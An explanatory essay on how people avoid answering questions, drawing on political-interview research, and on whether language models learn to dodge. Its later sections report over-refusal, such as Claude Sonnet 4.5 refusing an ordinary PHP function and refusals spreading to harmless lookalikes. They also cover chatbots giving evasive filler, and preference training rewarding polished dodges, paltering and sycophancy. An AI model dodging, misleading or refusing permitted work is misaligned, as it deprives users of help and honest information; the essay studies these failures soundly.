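# Non-answers in human-written data and whether language models learn to dodge questions

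## What it means not to answer a question

A non-answer is a response that does not give the information requested. People often give non-answers in ordinary conversation, and politicians are notorious for them. In several studies of British television interviews that Bull and Waddle review in *The Psychology of Political Communication* (2023), party leaders answered fewer than half of the interviewers' questions. Sociologists, psychologists and linguists have spent decades working out how to tell answers from responses that only resemble them.

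Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from huge amounts of human text. That text includes many interviews, company earnings calls and forum threads where questions go unanswered. Developers then tune the models on chosen examples and on ratings of their responses. Any of this could teach a model to respond to questions without answering them. Testing whether it does requires a fairly strict definition of an answer.

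### Questions and replies

Peter Bull, a psychologist at the University of York, defines a question by its function, as a request for information, because grammar alone does not settle what counts as one. "You've read the book I mentioned?" requests information, although it has the form of a statement. A teacher who greets a late pupil with "So what sort of time do you call this then?" is not asking for the time.

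Bull sorts responses into replies, which give the information requested; non-replies, which give none of it; and intermediate replies, which fall in between. A response is intermediate if the speaker implies the answer without stating it, answers only part of the question, or is interrupted by the interviewer before anyone can tell whether an answer was coming. Diana, Princess of Wales, implied her answer when Martin Bashir asked whether Camilla Parker Bowles had been a factor in the breakdown of her marriage and she said that "there were three of us in this marriage". Bull (1994) argued in *On identifying questions, replies, and non-replies in political interviews* that responses form a continuum and that a large proportion of them are intermediate.

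To apply the scheme, a researcher has to know what information the speaker requested, and here grammar does matter. *The Contrast Between Interrogatives and Questions* (1994), a linguistics paper, treats a question as something that defines a set of answers, and different kinds of question define the set differently:

- A yes/no question (linguists call it polar) asks the speaker to affirm or deny something. "Probably" will do, and so will "Only a little" in response to "Do you like London?"
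- An either/or question offers options. Choosing one is a reply, and so is a workable third option, as when someone offered tea or coffee asks for a glass of water.
- A wh- question (who, when, why, how and so on) asks for an item of a particular kind, such as a person, a time or a reason.

This lets a researcher check a response without guessing at motives. In 1992 the interviewer Robin Day asked who had told John Major, then the British prime minister, that he had become too aggressive. Major said he fancied that a number of people had, and moved on to the substance of the election. Answering a "who" question requires naming a person, and Major named nobody, so his response is a non-reply. Wording can mislead in both directions. Neil Kinnock, then the Labour leader, once began his response to a yes/no question about trade union power with "Yes", but only to acknowledge the question. He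 then denied having said what the interviewer attributed to him.

Bull tried the scheme on 1,045 questions from 33 interviews. About a fifth were not grammatically questions, but 92% of those functioned as yes/no questions, so the same criteria applied to them.

### One question, seven responses

Suppose a woman comes home from the garage with a bill for £640, and her husband asks, "How much did the repair cost?"

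| Kind of response | What she says | Is it a non-answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit answer | "£640." | No |
| Implied answer | "Well, there goes the £600 we saved for Spain." | Disputed |
| Partial answer | "The parts were £210." | Disputed |
| Change of subject | "They were so nice, they even washed the car." | Yes, a dodge |
| Vague generality | "These things are never cheap." | Yes, a dodge |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know, I haven't looked at the bill." | Yes, an abstention |
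| Refusal | "I'd rather not say." | Yes, a refusal |

A dodge is a covert non-answer: it looks like an answer but addresses something else, or stays too vague to commit the speaker to anything. A refusal is overt, because the speaker openly declines to respond. An abstention is a statement that one does not know or cannot tell, and it may be honest or an excuse. (If she has in fact read the bill, the "I don't know" in the table is a lie about what she knows.)

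Researchers' counts differ over the two disputed rows. Most husbands would accept the remark about Spain as close enough to an answer, but a strict coder who wants a figure for the repair would not. The price of the parts is true and relevant but leaves out the labour. Bull counts both responses as intermediate. But incomplete replies also appear on his list of ways of not replying to a question, which has grown to 43 techniques in *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025). So a partial answer can count as half a success in one tally and as an evasive technique in another. Even "these things are never cheap" gives some information, because people wouldn't normally say it about a £20 bill.

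Hedging and boilerplate are kinds of wording, and neither shows by itself whether the speaker answered. Hedging means qualifying a statement. "About £640, I think" is hedged but still answers the question. Boilerplate is stock wording that a speaker uses whatever the question, such as "We always try to get good value on the car." Researchers in political communication use "equivocation" as the broad term for unclear or evasive responses of any of these kinds.

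### How a dodge passes for an answer

The remark about Spain works because the husband assumes that it is relevant to his question. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on assumptions of this kind. He proposed that people talking to each other expect cooperation, which he spelled out in a set of maxims. One of these, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant." In one of his examples, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person mentions being low on petrol and the other replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open and has petrol to sell, because otherwise the remark would be pointless.

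A dodge relies on the same inference. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998), a conference paper, observes that evasions appear to imply the information that a cooperative answer would have given. A husband who hears how nice the garage was may conclude that the bill was small, though his wife has told him nothing about it. Grice's maxim explains why a dodge can succeed, but it is much less useful for detecting one, because people also change the subject for good reasons. Grice admitted that he found such questions about relevance "exceedingly difficult".

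In *Answers and evasions*, the sociologist Steven Clayman (2001) drew on more than 100 American and British news interviews and divided resistance to questions into overt and covert kinds. Speakers who resist overtly admit that they are departing from the question, then limit the damage by asking the interviewer's permission, promising "just one comment", or giving a reason. Speakers who refuse outright almost always give a reason, usually one that attributes the refusal to circumstances. For example, Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, declined to say where interest rates were going by citing a three-and-a-half-year-old policy of not commenting on markets. Citing a policy makes the refusal impersonal and discourages the interviewer from asking again.

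Speakers who covertly resist a question make their reply look like an answer. One technique is to repeat a key word from the question in a new sense. An interviewer asked Jill Knight, a British opponent of abortion, how concerned she was about a bill that would shorten the time limit for legal abortions. Knight spoke with feeling about public concern, but she meant concern about late abortions, which was her reason for supporting the bill. Another technique is to restate the question and then answer the restatement. When a journalist at the 1988 vice-presidential debate asked Dan Quayle what he would do first if the president became incapacitated, Quayle said he would pray and hold a meeting. He then said the question kept going back to his qualifications, and talked about those. The panel asked him the question twice more.

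A covert shift works only if neither the interviewer nor the audience notices it. A speaker who is caught looks devious, and cannot apologise for a shift they have been pretending not to make. An interviewer once told a spokesman for the presidential candidate Ross Perot that he had given a good answer but "never answered my question".

Clayman uses "evade" only for responses that the participants themselves treat as inadequate, because the word implies misconduct. Bull prefers "non-reply" for a similar reason. "Dodge" also implies misconduct. Applied to a language model, "dodge" describes how a text relates to a question, whether or not there is any intention behind the text.

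### Lies and legitimate non-answers

A lie can be a direct answer. If the wife falsely says "£300", she has still given her husband the kind of information he asked for. Someone can also dodge a question without saying anything false.

Researchers disagree about how different equivocation is from deception. The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues hold that equivocation is neither a false message nor a clear truth, and that people use it to avoid both. Bull and Waddle partly disagree. They use a definition of deception as an act intended to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, which means true or vague words can deceive as well as false ones can. One of Clayman's transcripts shows how hard it can be to tell equivocation from deception. In 1995 an interviewer pressed John Deutch, the US deputy secretary of defense, on whether American troops had been exposed to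 chemical weapons in the Gulf War. Deutch denied "widespread" use. Asked about any use at all, he denied "offensive" use, and asked about accidental exposure, he went back to denying that it was widespread. All of these denials could be true, but a viewer who missed the adjectives would have heard a plain no. Whether Deutch was deceiving anyone depends on what he knew and what he wanted viewers to believe, which we can't determine from the transcript.

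Not answering is sometimes the right response, most clearly when a question has a false premise. A politician who gives a reason when asked "Why do you think your party is going to lose the next election?" has conceded that it will lose. Robin Day asked John Major why he had changed his mind about proportional representation, which Major had never supported. The useful response to such a question is to correct the premise. If a question really is unclear, asking what it means can be just as reasonable.

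An honest "I don't know" is also a way of not answering. Grice's maxims can conflict, and a speaker who lacks evidence must either say less than the listener wants or say something unfounded. Admitting ignorance is then the cooperative choice. But interviewers seldom accept it on its own. In Clayman's material, speakers who say they don't know usually explain why the information is missing, as a cancer researcher did when he said that nobody had yet begun to explore whether a new treatment would work for other diseases.

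Bull's 43 techniques for not replying include ignoring the question and insulting the interviewer, but also attacking a false premise, requesting clarification and pleading ignorance. He groups them together deliberately, because he wants to describe non-replies without judging them. Counting every non-reply as a dodge would therefore overstate how evasive people are. The same is true of language models, which are asked many questions that rest on mistakes or have no known answer.

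### Why people equivocate

Bavelas, at the University of Victoria in Canada, argued that evasive answers come mainly from the situation rather than the speaker's character. On this theory, people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences for them and they still have to respond. Peter Bull's article in The Psychologist, *Slippery politicians?* (2003), gives the example of a good friend who has given you an ugly present and asks, "Did you like the gift?" Saying yes would be a lie and saying no would be unkind, so people say that they appreciate the thought. Tony Blair faced the same problem in 2001, when David Dimbleby asked him whether he was ashamed of British railways. Saying yes would have condemned his own government after four years in office, and hardly anyone would have believed a no. Blair said that he was "not proud" of them.

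*A Situational Explanation of Discourse* (Bavelas, Black and colleagues, 1986) measures equivocation along four dimensions, each phrased as a question about the message. The garage bill example illustrates a poor score on each.

- **Sender:** to what extent is this the speaker's own opinion? ("The mechanic thinks it was a fair price.")
- **Content:** how clear is it? ("It was, you know, what it was.")
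- **Receiver:** to what extent does the speaker address the person who asked? (She tells the dog that cars are a curse.)
- **Context:** to what extent is it a direct answer to the question? ("These things are never cheap.")

The fourth dimension is closest to Bull's idea of a reply, and it is the one on which people equivocated in all 19 of the group's earlier experiments. In one, students imagined that they were members of parliament and that a reporter had asked which of two highway routes they preferred. They named a route when it was plainly better and more popular, but wrote vague replies that named neither when they believed their constituents were evenly split. The students were not politicians, and they had time to compose their replies, so neither haste nor clumsiness explains the difference.

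The group then studied a real situation at the 1984 convention where Canada's Liberal Party chose a new leader. An experimenter asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the front-runner. Turner's supporters could just say yes, but supporters of his rival Jean Chrétien had to either praise Turner or criticize their own party. Judges rated the Chrétien supporters' responses as less direct and less clearly their own opinion, while ratings for content and receiver did not differ significantly between the two groups. The Chrétien supporters also took longer to start speaking, an average of 1.8 seconds compared with 0.75 for Turner's supporters.

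This is thin evidence on its own. The experimenter interviewed 38 delegates, but the judges scored only 12 responses, six from each camp. The response they scored as least direct begins "Ah no. I really don't", then goes on at length about Alberta. By Bull's criteria, that is a blunt reply. Rating how direct a response feels is different from checking whether it contains the requested information, so the two measurements can disagree.

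The laboratory experiments are better evidence that conflict produces equivocation. Bavelas and colleagues also conclude that equivocation requires such a conflict, which looks too strong. Bull and Waddle report that in 18 interviews from the 1992 British election campaign, politicians equivocated on 64% of the questions that put them in such a conflict. They answered 60% of the questions that did not, so they failed to answer 40% of those in full. The researchers may have missed some bad consequences of answering, or people may also dodge out of habit or because they would rather talk about something else.

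### How an assistant is made

Developers build a chatbot assistant in three broad stages, and it could pick up non-answers at any of them. They first train a network, called a base model, on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. When a base model is given a question, it continues the document in some likely way. After a page of quiz questions, the likely continuation is an answer, but after half a transcript of a political interview, it may well be a non-reply. Next, the developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples of prompts and responses so that it behaves like an assistant. They deliberately include some non-answers in these examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests or admissions of ignorance. The model may then give the same wording in response to questions its developers wanted it to answer.

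The last stage is preference training, which pushes the model towards responses that people or automated judges rate higher. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which one a rater would prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that score well. This stage can teach the model to dodge questions even if nobody writes a dodge for it to copy. That can happen if raters prefer a smooth, agreeable response to a blunt answer or a bare "I don't know", or if they fail to notice, as television audiences sometimes do, that a fluent paragraph hasn't answered the question. Raters who check each response for the information requested would push the model the other way.

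## Four explanations of why a model might dodge

A model might dodge questions because it copies evasive text, over-applies the refusals it was taught, or learns to please raters. Each of these three explanations traces dodging to one stage of training. In the fourth explanation, training instead removes honest non-answers, so models answer questions they shouldn't. Most of the writing on all four is about a related problem, such as false answers or needless refusals, so applying it to dodges requires a further inference.

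### Copied from people

The best template for this reasoning is an argument about falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives two reasons why a language model might answer a question falsely. It may have learned too little from its training text, as when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. Or it may have learned to reproduce false claims in that text. If people often write that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, then that is a likely continuation of a question about knuckles, and training pushes the model towards it. Lin and colleagues call this an "imitative falsehood", meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Larger models predict text better, so they should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but produce more imitative falsehoods.

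Much of the argument about false answers also applies to evasive ones. Training a base model minimises the average negative log of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If a fraction *q* of questions in some kind of transcript get a non-answer, and the model gives non-answers a total probability of *p*, its average loss on that choice is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A perfect predictor would therefore dodge exactly as often as people do in that kind of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a base model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so ordinary training should remove most of the mismatch.

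The value of *q* depends heavily on the kind of text, so copying predicts dodges mainly where the prompt resembles an evasive setting such as a political interview. Copying also predicts a slightly different effect of model size than the falsehood argument does. A larger base model should get closer to the human rate of dodging in each setting, so it could dodge more or less than a small one.

How often a model dodges also depends on how the software picks words. Lin and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next word. A habit shared by a fifth of speakers might never show up under that setting, but it would appear in about a fifth of responses if the software sampled words in proportion to their probability.

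*TruthfulQA* was not designed to detect dodges. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, along with true but irrelevant answers. They point out that a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by saying "No comment" to every question, so they score informativeness separately. Extending the argument from falsehoods to evasions is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

The blogger Hoffman applies the idea to evasion in *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*. Hoffman asked several chatbots whether Iran had aimed its retaliatory strikes at military targets. Grok both affirmed and denied it in the same reply, several turns in a row, and Claude wrote a filler paragraph just as its own analysis was nearing a conclusion. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept returning to the official 165°F for cooked poultry, even after working through government data that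 supported lower temperatures held for longer. Hoffman reads the filler and hedging as traces of how people write when an argument threatens an official story. The evidence is a handful of conversations, and Claude wrote much of the analysis. These were also tuned chatbots, so the poultry advice could just as easily come from a developer's caution about food safety.

### Taught by developers

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the character the model is meant to have. *Claude's Constitution* asks the model by default not to share personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. It also condemns deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, calling them "epistemic cowardice". A model therefore has to learn to withhold some opinions without learning to be vague whenever a subject is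 controversial. People who favour this explanation think that training examples are a poor way to teach this distinction.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, attribute the difficulty to how developers assemble their data. Each batch of examples shows a behaviour the developers want, but rarely shows where it should stop. A batch of refusals, for example, contains dangerous requests but very few innocent ones that look similar. The model has to infer the boundary, and it may use any feature the examples share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary PHP function called "purchaseVoucher", apparently because the financial vocabulary suggested fraud.

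Stock wording may make this worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, treat a prompt *x* as carrying a signal about meaning and a signal about surface wording:

φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*)

Kim and Kim offer this as a way of thinking about the problem and do not claim that a network keeps the two signals apart. Suppose the training examples answer "How do I blow up a house?" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and answer hundreds of other dangerous requests in nearly the same words. The apology doesn't mention houses or explosives, so the model can easily tie it to alarming phrases such as "blow up". If it does, someone who asks how to blow up a balloon gets the same apology. An explanation of why a request is dangerous has to change with the request, so they expect explanations to tie a refusal more closely to the request's meaning.

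Teaching a model one response could also affect its other responses by changing its general character. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. They fear that if Claude followed this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude might generalise to being an entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. Similarly, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, report that models trained on remarks about everyday events, written as if by someone who feels incapable, answered factual questions with "I don't know" more often than models trained on the opposite attitude.

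The surface wording and character explanations lead to different predictions. If refusals spread through wording, the model should refuse harmless questions that look like forbidden ones but still answer a question about the capital of Peru. If they spread through character, the model could become evasive about almost anything.

### Rewarded by raters

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that preference training rewards answers for seeming good. Raters comparing two responses usually judge them by how helpful, comprehensive and polished they are. A rater who can't check the content can still judge the polish. DeVilling is mainly concerned with confident fabrication, but a polished paragraph that misses the question could win comparisons in the same way.

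Raters also prefer responses that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the causes of false answers. On a divisive question, that preference can favour a response that takes no position. Suppose raters split evenly over whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and the model can either say yes or produce something warm and vague. Raters who oppose the ban prefer the vague response nine times in ten, and raters who support it prefer the vague response three times in ten. The vague response then wins 60% of the comparisons (half of 90% plus half of 30%). These figures are invented, but the argument only requires that the vague response beats an answer raters disagree with more reliably than it loses to one they agree with.

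The students in the highway experiment by Bavelas and her colleagues faced a similar dilemma. A model under preference training has no constituents, but the pooled ratings could also push it toward dodging questions.

The strongest version of this explanation covers more than divisive politics. A user who asks whether a business plan is any good may rate "no" poorly even if it is right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (saying true things in order to mislead) to training for user satisfaction. A model can use any of the three in place of an answer. But the explanation works only if raters miss the dodge or don't mind it.

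### Removed by training

Kalai and colleagues instead object that tuned models answer too much. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. Because a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" can't, a model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. Vague answers are at a disadvantage too. If the question asks for a date, "September 30" might earn the point, but "sometime in autumn" probably can't.

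*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from test scores to human ratings, on the grounds that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. DeVilling agrees that raters mark down admissions of ignorance. If so, neither test scores nor ratings would do much to reward a model for abstaining.

The result is usually a wrong answer, such as an invented birthday, rather than a dodge. If this view is right, a tuned model should look direct when we count only non-answers.

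Training can only remove abstentions that the model would otherwise have produced, so the argument works best if base models say "I don't know" fairly often. In part of their mathematical analysis, Kalai and colleagues suppose that the training text gives the correct answer to a question with probability α and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α. By the copying argument, a well-fitted base model would reproduce that proportion. It might not learn to judge well when to abstain, because people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know the answer, and the model may have read it elsewhere. People who don't know the answer to a stranger's question online can also say nothing, which leaves no text to copy.

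### How all four could be true

These explanations are compatible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes several causes of false answers and calls them complementary, and non-answers vary at least as much as false answers do. The same chatbot could refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because it was trained on examples of refusals, invent a birthday because tests reward guessing, and praise a weak novel at length without giving the verdict its author asked for because raters like praise. It might also write a convincing evasive answer for a minister when asked to continue a press conference, because its training data contains thousands of such answers.

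The causes may also interact inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of dangerous requests with refusals caused by lack of knowledge. The two share a main pattern of internal activity, while features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the network's final layers. If this holds widely, training a model to be more cautious about danger might also make it more likely to say that it doesn't know.

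The table gives what each explanation predicts when taken alone.

| Explanation | Base models | Tuned models | Ordinary questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from people | Dodge about as often as people do in similar text | Keep some of the habit | Mostly answers, unless the prompt resembles an evasive setting | More dodges, as with people |
| Taught by developers | No taught formulas, apart from any in their training text | More refusals and stock phrases | Refusals of harmless lookalikes, or wider caution | Many refusals, some of them intended |
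| Rewarded by raters | No effect | More smooth, agreeable dodges | Dodges where a plain answer would disappoint | Vague responses that offend few raters |
| Removed by training | More "I don't know" than after tuning | Fewer abstentions, more wrong guesses | Guesses where the model lacks the answer | Little to say, since most tests have one right answer |

### Where they part

Copying depends most on how often people fail to answer in text that resembles a user's question to an assistant. A total for the whole internet would not be enough to judge this, because a model responds according to the kind of text it is given. If forum threads and question-and-answer pages mostly contain answers, then even many evasive answers from politicians elsewhere in the data should have little effect on how a model answers a question about a dishwasher.

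Base models are the cleanest comparison, because developers haven't yet taught them to refuse and raters haven't scored their answers. If a base model dodged ordinary questions, that would strongly support copying, whereas if it answered them, the later stages of training would be the more likely cause. Refusals of harmful requests are weaker evidence. Some base models refuse these requests, but so do people, and web text gathered since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 contains chatbot refusals. A recent base model may therefore be copying refusals that another company taught its assistant.

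How far taught refusals spread is disputed. Needless refusals of questions about balloons would support the view that they spread through surface wording. If taught refusals also make a model avoid saying which of two dishwashers is better, something broader than wording must have spread.

The two views of preference training can both be true, although one requires judges to overlook or forgive dodges and the other requires them to spot and punish abstentions. An "I don't know" is much easier to spot than a dodge, so the same judge could easily punish the first and reward the second. A model could then become less honest by learning to replace an open admission of ignorance with a paragraph that only sounds like an answer.

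So we would learn little from comparing only the total rate of non-answers before and after preference training. Suppose a model fails to answer 20 questions in 100 both times, but goes from 15 abstentions and 5 dodges to 5 abstentions and 15 dodges. The total would not change, even though both views of preference training would be right.

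## How often politicians answer the question

Political interviews are an obvious place for a base model to learn to dodge, and researchers have been counting how often politicians answer questions in them for more than thirty years.

Peter Bull and Kate Mayer made one of the earlier counts in *How not to answer questions in political interviews* (1993). They analysed eight televised interviews from the 1987 British general election with Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, and Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader. Thatcher failed to reply to 56% of the questions and Kinnock to 59%. Bull and Mayer sorted these non-replies into 11 broad categories and compared how often each leader used each one. The correlation between the two profiles was .93, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the leaders avoided questions in much the same way. However, both relied far more on making political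 points than on anything else, and one dominant category out of 11 can produce a high correlation by itself.

Thatcher answered 39% of questions in 1987, according to ITV's *Theresa May ‘more evasive’ than her Tory predecessors, say academics* (2019). This figure and the 56% for non-answers need not add up to 100%, because a response can also be intermediate. If both figures come from the same interviews, about 5% of her responses were intermediate.

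### Ways of not replying

A politician who makes a political point uses the response to attack opponents, praise their own side or present a policy. Campaigns coach people to do this. Clayman recounts how a media adviser told Al Gore, then Bill Clinton's running mate, during a commercial break not to be afraid to "turn" interviewers' questions. If they asked about abortion, the adviser suggested, Gore could say he wanted to talk about the new direction he and Clinton had in mind for the country.

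Other techniques are more specialised:

- Putting the answer off. In the 2017 election campaign an interviewer asked Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, how many pensioners would lose their winter fuel allowance. She said that the government would consult people about the level.
- Giving a general answer to a specific question. When an audience member asked about the fall in nurses' pay, May talked about public sector pay and did not mention nurses.
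- Answering for the party. Andrew Neil asked Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, eight times whether he personally supported renewing Trident, Britain's nuclear weapons system. Corbyn kept replying that keeping Trident was Labour policy.
- Pleading ignorance. John Major made a speciality of this, and Donald Trump did it too, as Bull observed in *Piers Morgan interviews Donald Trump*, when Morgan brought up the British politicians who wanted to ban him from the country.
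- Taking the question literally. An interviewer asked Major whether rooming houses in Brixton and Downing Street were "not so far apart after all". In the exchange, which Bott quotes in a series on equivocation, he replied that they were about four miles apart as the crow flies.
- Turning on the interviewer. Waddle and Bull studied eight British party leaders and found that all but one sometimes responded with a remark about the interviewer instead of an answer. Most of these remarks were critical, but over a quarter were friendly. They worked well as a diversion from troublesome questions.

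The first three examples come from The Conversation's *Who dodges more questions, Theresa May or Jeremy Corbyn?* (2017), an article by Bull.

Politicians often combine techniques. Bull also analysed May's responses to Corbyn at Prime Minister's Questions, where the leader of the opposition questions the prime minister in parliament. When she equivocated, she made political points 92% of the time. She ignored the question in 43% of these responses, modified it in 26%, made a personal attack in 23%, stated or implied that she had already answered in 19%, and acknowledged the question without answering it in 16%. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because one response can use several techniques. Bull classes all of these techniques as covert except political points and personal attacks.

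### Reply rates

The reply rate is the share of questions that receive an explicit answer. Published rates for politicians range from about a tenth to nearly three quarters, depending mostly on who is asking and where.

| Speakers | Setting | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Thatcher, Kinnock, Major and Paddy Ashdown | 33 televised interviews, 1987–1992 | 46% |
| Thatcher and Kinnock | A separate set of interviews | 39% |
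| Three British party leaders | Professional interviewers, 2001 election | 47% |
| The same three leaders | Members of the public, 2001 election | 73% |
| British party leaders | 26 interviews, 2015 and 2017 elections | 38% |
| Theresa May | Two interviews with Andrew Marr, 2016 | 14% and 42% |
| David Cameron | 20 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions | 21% |
| Theresa May | 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions | 11% |
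| Members of Japan's parliament | 133 interviews, 2012–2013 | 41% |

The 46% figure describes only four party leaders, but researchers quote it more than any other, often as a fact about politicians in general. According to Bull's *Equivocation*, eight of the 33 interviews date from the 1987 election and 18 from the 1992 election, and the other seven are all with Major. Most of the sample therefore comes from the last weeks before a vote, when a careless answer can do the most damage. The linguist Sandra Harris (1991), who was not part of Bull's group, supports the finding with a rate of 39% in different interviews, but she too was studying Thatcher and Kinnock.

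Later leaders answered about as often or slightly less often. Waddle and Bull studied 26 interviews that eight politicians gave in 2015 and 2017. Bull puts the politicians' average reply rate at 43% for the 2015 election and 34% for the 2017 election.

A single interview is weak evidence of how evasive a politician is. May answered 14% of Marr's questions in her first interview with him as prime minister and 42% in October of the same year. In 2019 ITV reported that she was more evasive than earlier Conservative prime ministers. That was probably true at Prime Minister's Questions, where *Can't answer?* (Bull and Strawson, 2020) found that her reply rate averaged 11% over 23 sessions, about half of Cameron's. But in the 2017 campaign her reply rates were similar to Corbyn's. Marr got answers to 31% of his questions from Corbyn and 29% from May, while Neil got 24% from Corbyn and 25% from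 May. All four rates are low, and they differ more between the interviewers than between the politicians.

### Hard questions

These rates would be weak evidence about politicians in particular if anybody would have dodged the same questions. Bavelas's theory suggests that most people would dodge a question with no safe answer, and interviewers are skilled at asking such questions.

Bull tested this using the 2001 election, when both main British television channels let members of the public question the party leaders alongside professional interviewers. He analysed six of these sessions for an article in The Psychologist. The leaders answered 73% of the public's questions and 47% of the interviewers'. Bull judged that 58% of the interviewers' questions left the politician without a safe answer, compared with 19% of the public's. He suggests that voters mostly wanted to know where a party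 stood, while interviewers were trying to expose inconsistencies.

The same pattern appears in five interviews that Tony Blair gave in 1997. Labour had abandoned many of its old policies, so a direct answer about the change would either condemn his party's past or make him look like an opportunist. Most questions about modernisation put him in this position. He typically equivocated on those and answered the rest, and the correlation between type of question and type of response was .87.

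This is decent evidence that hard questions cause much of the evasion, but it depends on a coder's judgment of whether each question had a safe answer. A coder who has already seen the politician evade a question can easily conclude that it had none.

Where a question comes from doesn't seem to matter much by itself. After becoming Labour leader in 2015, Corbyn began reading out questions from members of the public at Prime Minister's Questions. Cameron answered 23% of these and 20% of the others, which is not a significant difference. The leader of the opposition was still asking the public's questions, in a chamber full of rival politicians.

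Some studies deliberately sample interviews where evasion is likely. *And we are stuck in one place, Minister*, a study of Slovak politicians, uses five radio interviews chosen for their highly conflictual questions. This is a sensible way to collect examples of evasion, but a rate calculated from such interviews would not show how often politicians evade questions in general.

### Are politicians worse than other people?

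The non-politicians usually compared with politicians are a poor guide to how often ordinary people answer questions. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison in its introduction, stating that politicians answer 39–46% of questions in televised interviews and non-politicians answer 70–89%. The first range comes from the 39% and 46% in the British studies. The second comes from three interviews, in which Louise Woodward, a British au pair convicted of manslaughter, answered 70% of the questions, Diana, Princess of Wales, answered 78%, and Monica Lewinsky answered 89%. All three were talking about their own lives, and none of them had to defend a party's record or win an election.

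A much larger Japanese study, *‘Ducking and Diving’* (Feldman, Kinoshita and Bull, 2016), found a smaller difference. It analysed 5,084 questions from interviews with 194 people on three television programmes. Members of the national parliament gave fully direct answers to 41.4% of their questions, and local politicians to 43.6%. Non-politicians did so for only 52.3%, although most were experts, such as professors and economists, invited to explain things to viewers. The gap between them and the national politicians was 11 percentage points, compared with 33 points between the averages for the three celebrity interviews and Bull's 33 political interviews.

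Feldman's earlier work had put the rate for Japanese politicians below 10%. The later study's rate is about four times as high, probably because it defined a full reply differently rather than because politicians became that much more candid within a decade. Its coders scored each response from 1 to 6 on Bavelas's four dimensions and treated only a score of 1 as a full reply. The national politicians got a 1 for directness on 41.4% of questions, but for clearly giving their own opinion on just 8.9%, and for clearly addressing the person who asked on 0.4%. If a full reply had to be both direct and clearly the speaker's own opinion, the rate would fall below 10%.

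The strict threshold also excludes many answers that came close to meeting it. Directness scores averaged about 2.4 on questions about political issues and 2.3 on other questions, both much closer to "direct answer" than to "totally unrelated".

One of the study's examples shows how much the classification of a reply depends on the coder's judgment. A journalist asked the defence minister, Morimoto Satoshi, what speed the Osprey aircraft could reach. He said "More than double," and added that its radius of action was more than four times as great. Feldman and colleagues call this reply incomprehensible and a complete failure to answer, but they also suggest that he was comparing the Osprey with the helicopter Japan was then using. A viewer who made the same guess would have learned something about the Osprey's speed, and might well have called the reply a partial answer.

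### American and Romanian presidents

Computer scientists have recently built larger collections of political questions and responses, mainly to train software to detect evasion. Thomas and colleagues used 287 interviews from the White House website, covering George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Human annotators labelled each response as a clear reply, an ambivalent reply or a clear non-reply. In the training portion, 30.5% of responses are clear replies, 59.2% are ambivalent and 10.3% are clear non-replies (Syed and Pedersen, 2026, *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*).

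The "ambivalent" label covers five kinds of response: those that imply the answer, answer only part of the question, stay too general, shift to a different point, or ignore the question. In the garage example, the wife's remarks about the money saved for Spain and about the washed car would both be ambivalent, though only the first gives her husband any idea of the bill. Clear non-replies aren't dodges either, because they consist of refusals, admissions of ignorance and requests for clarification. The labels therefore don't show that American presidents dodge about 60% or 70% of questions.

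The results also depend on how the researchers divided up the questions. Journalists who may get only one turn often ask several things at once. Thomas and colleagues used ChatGPT to split these compound questions, and the annotators labelled the response to each part separately. If a reporter asks a president whether he will raise taxes, by how much and when, and the president says "Yes, next year", the annotators would record two clear replies and one failure to answer. Under Bull's scheme, the whole response would count as one partial reply.

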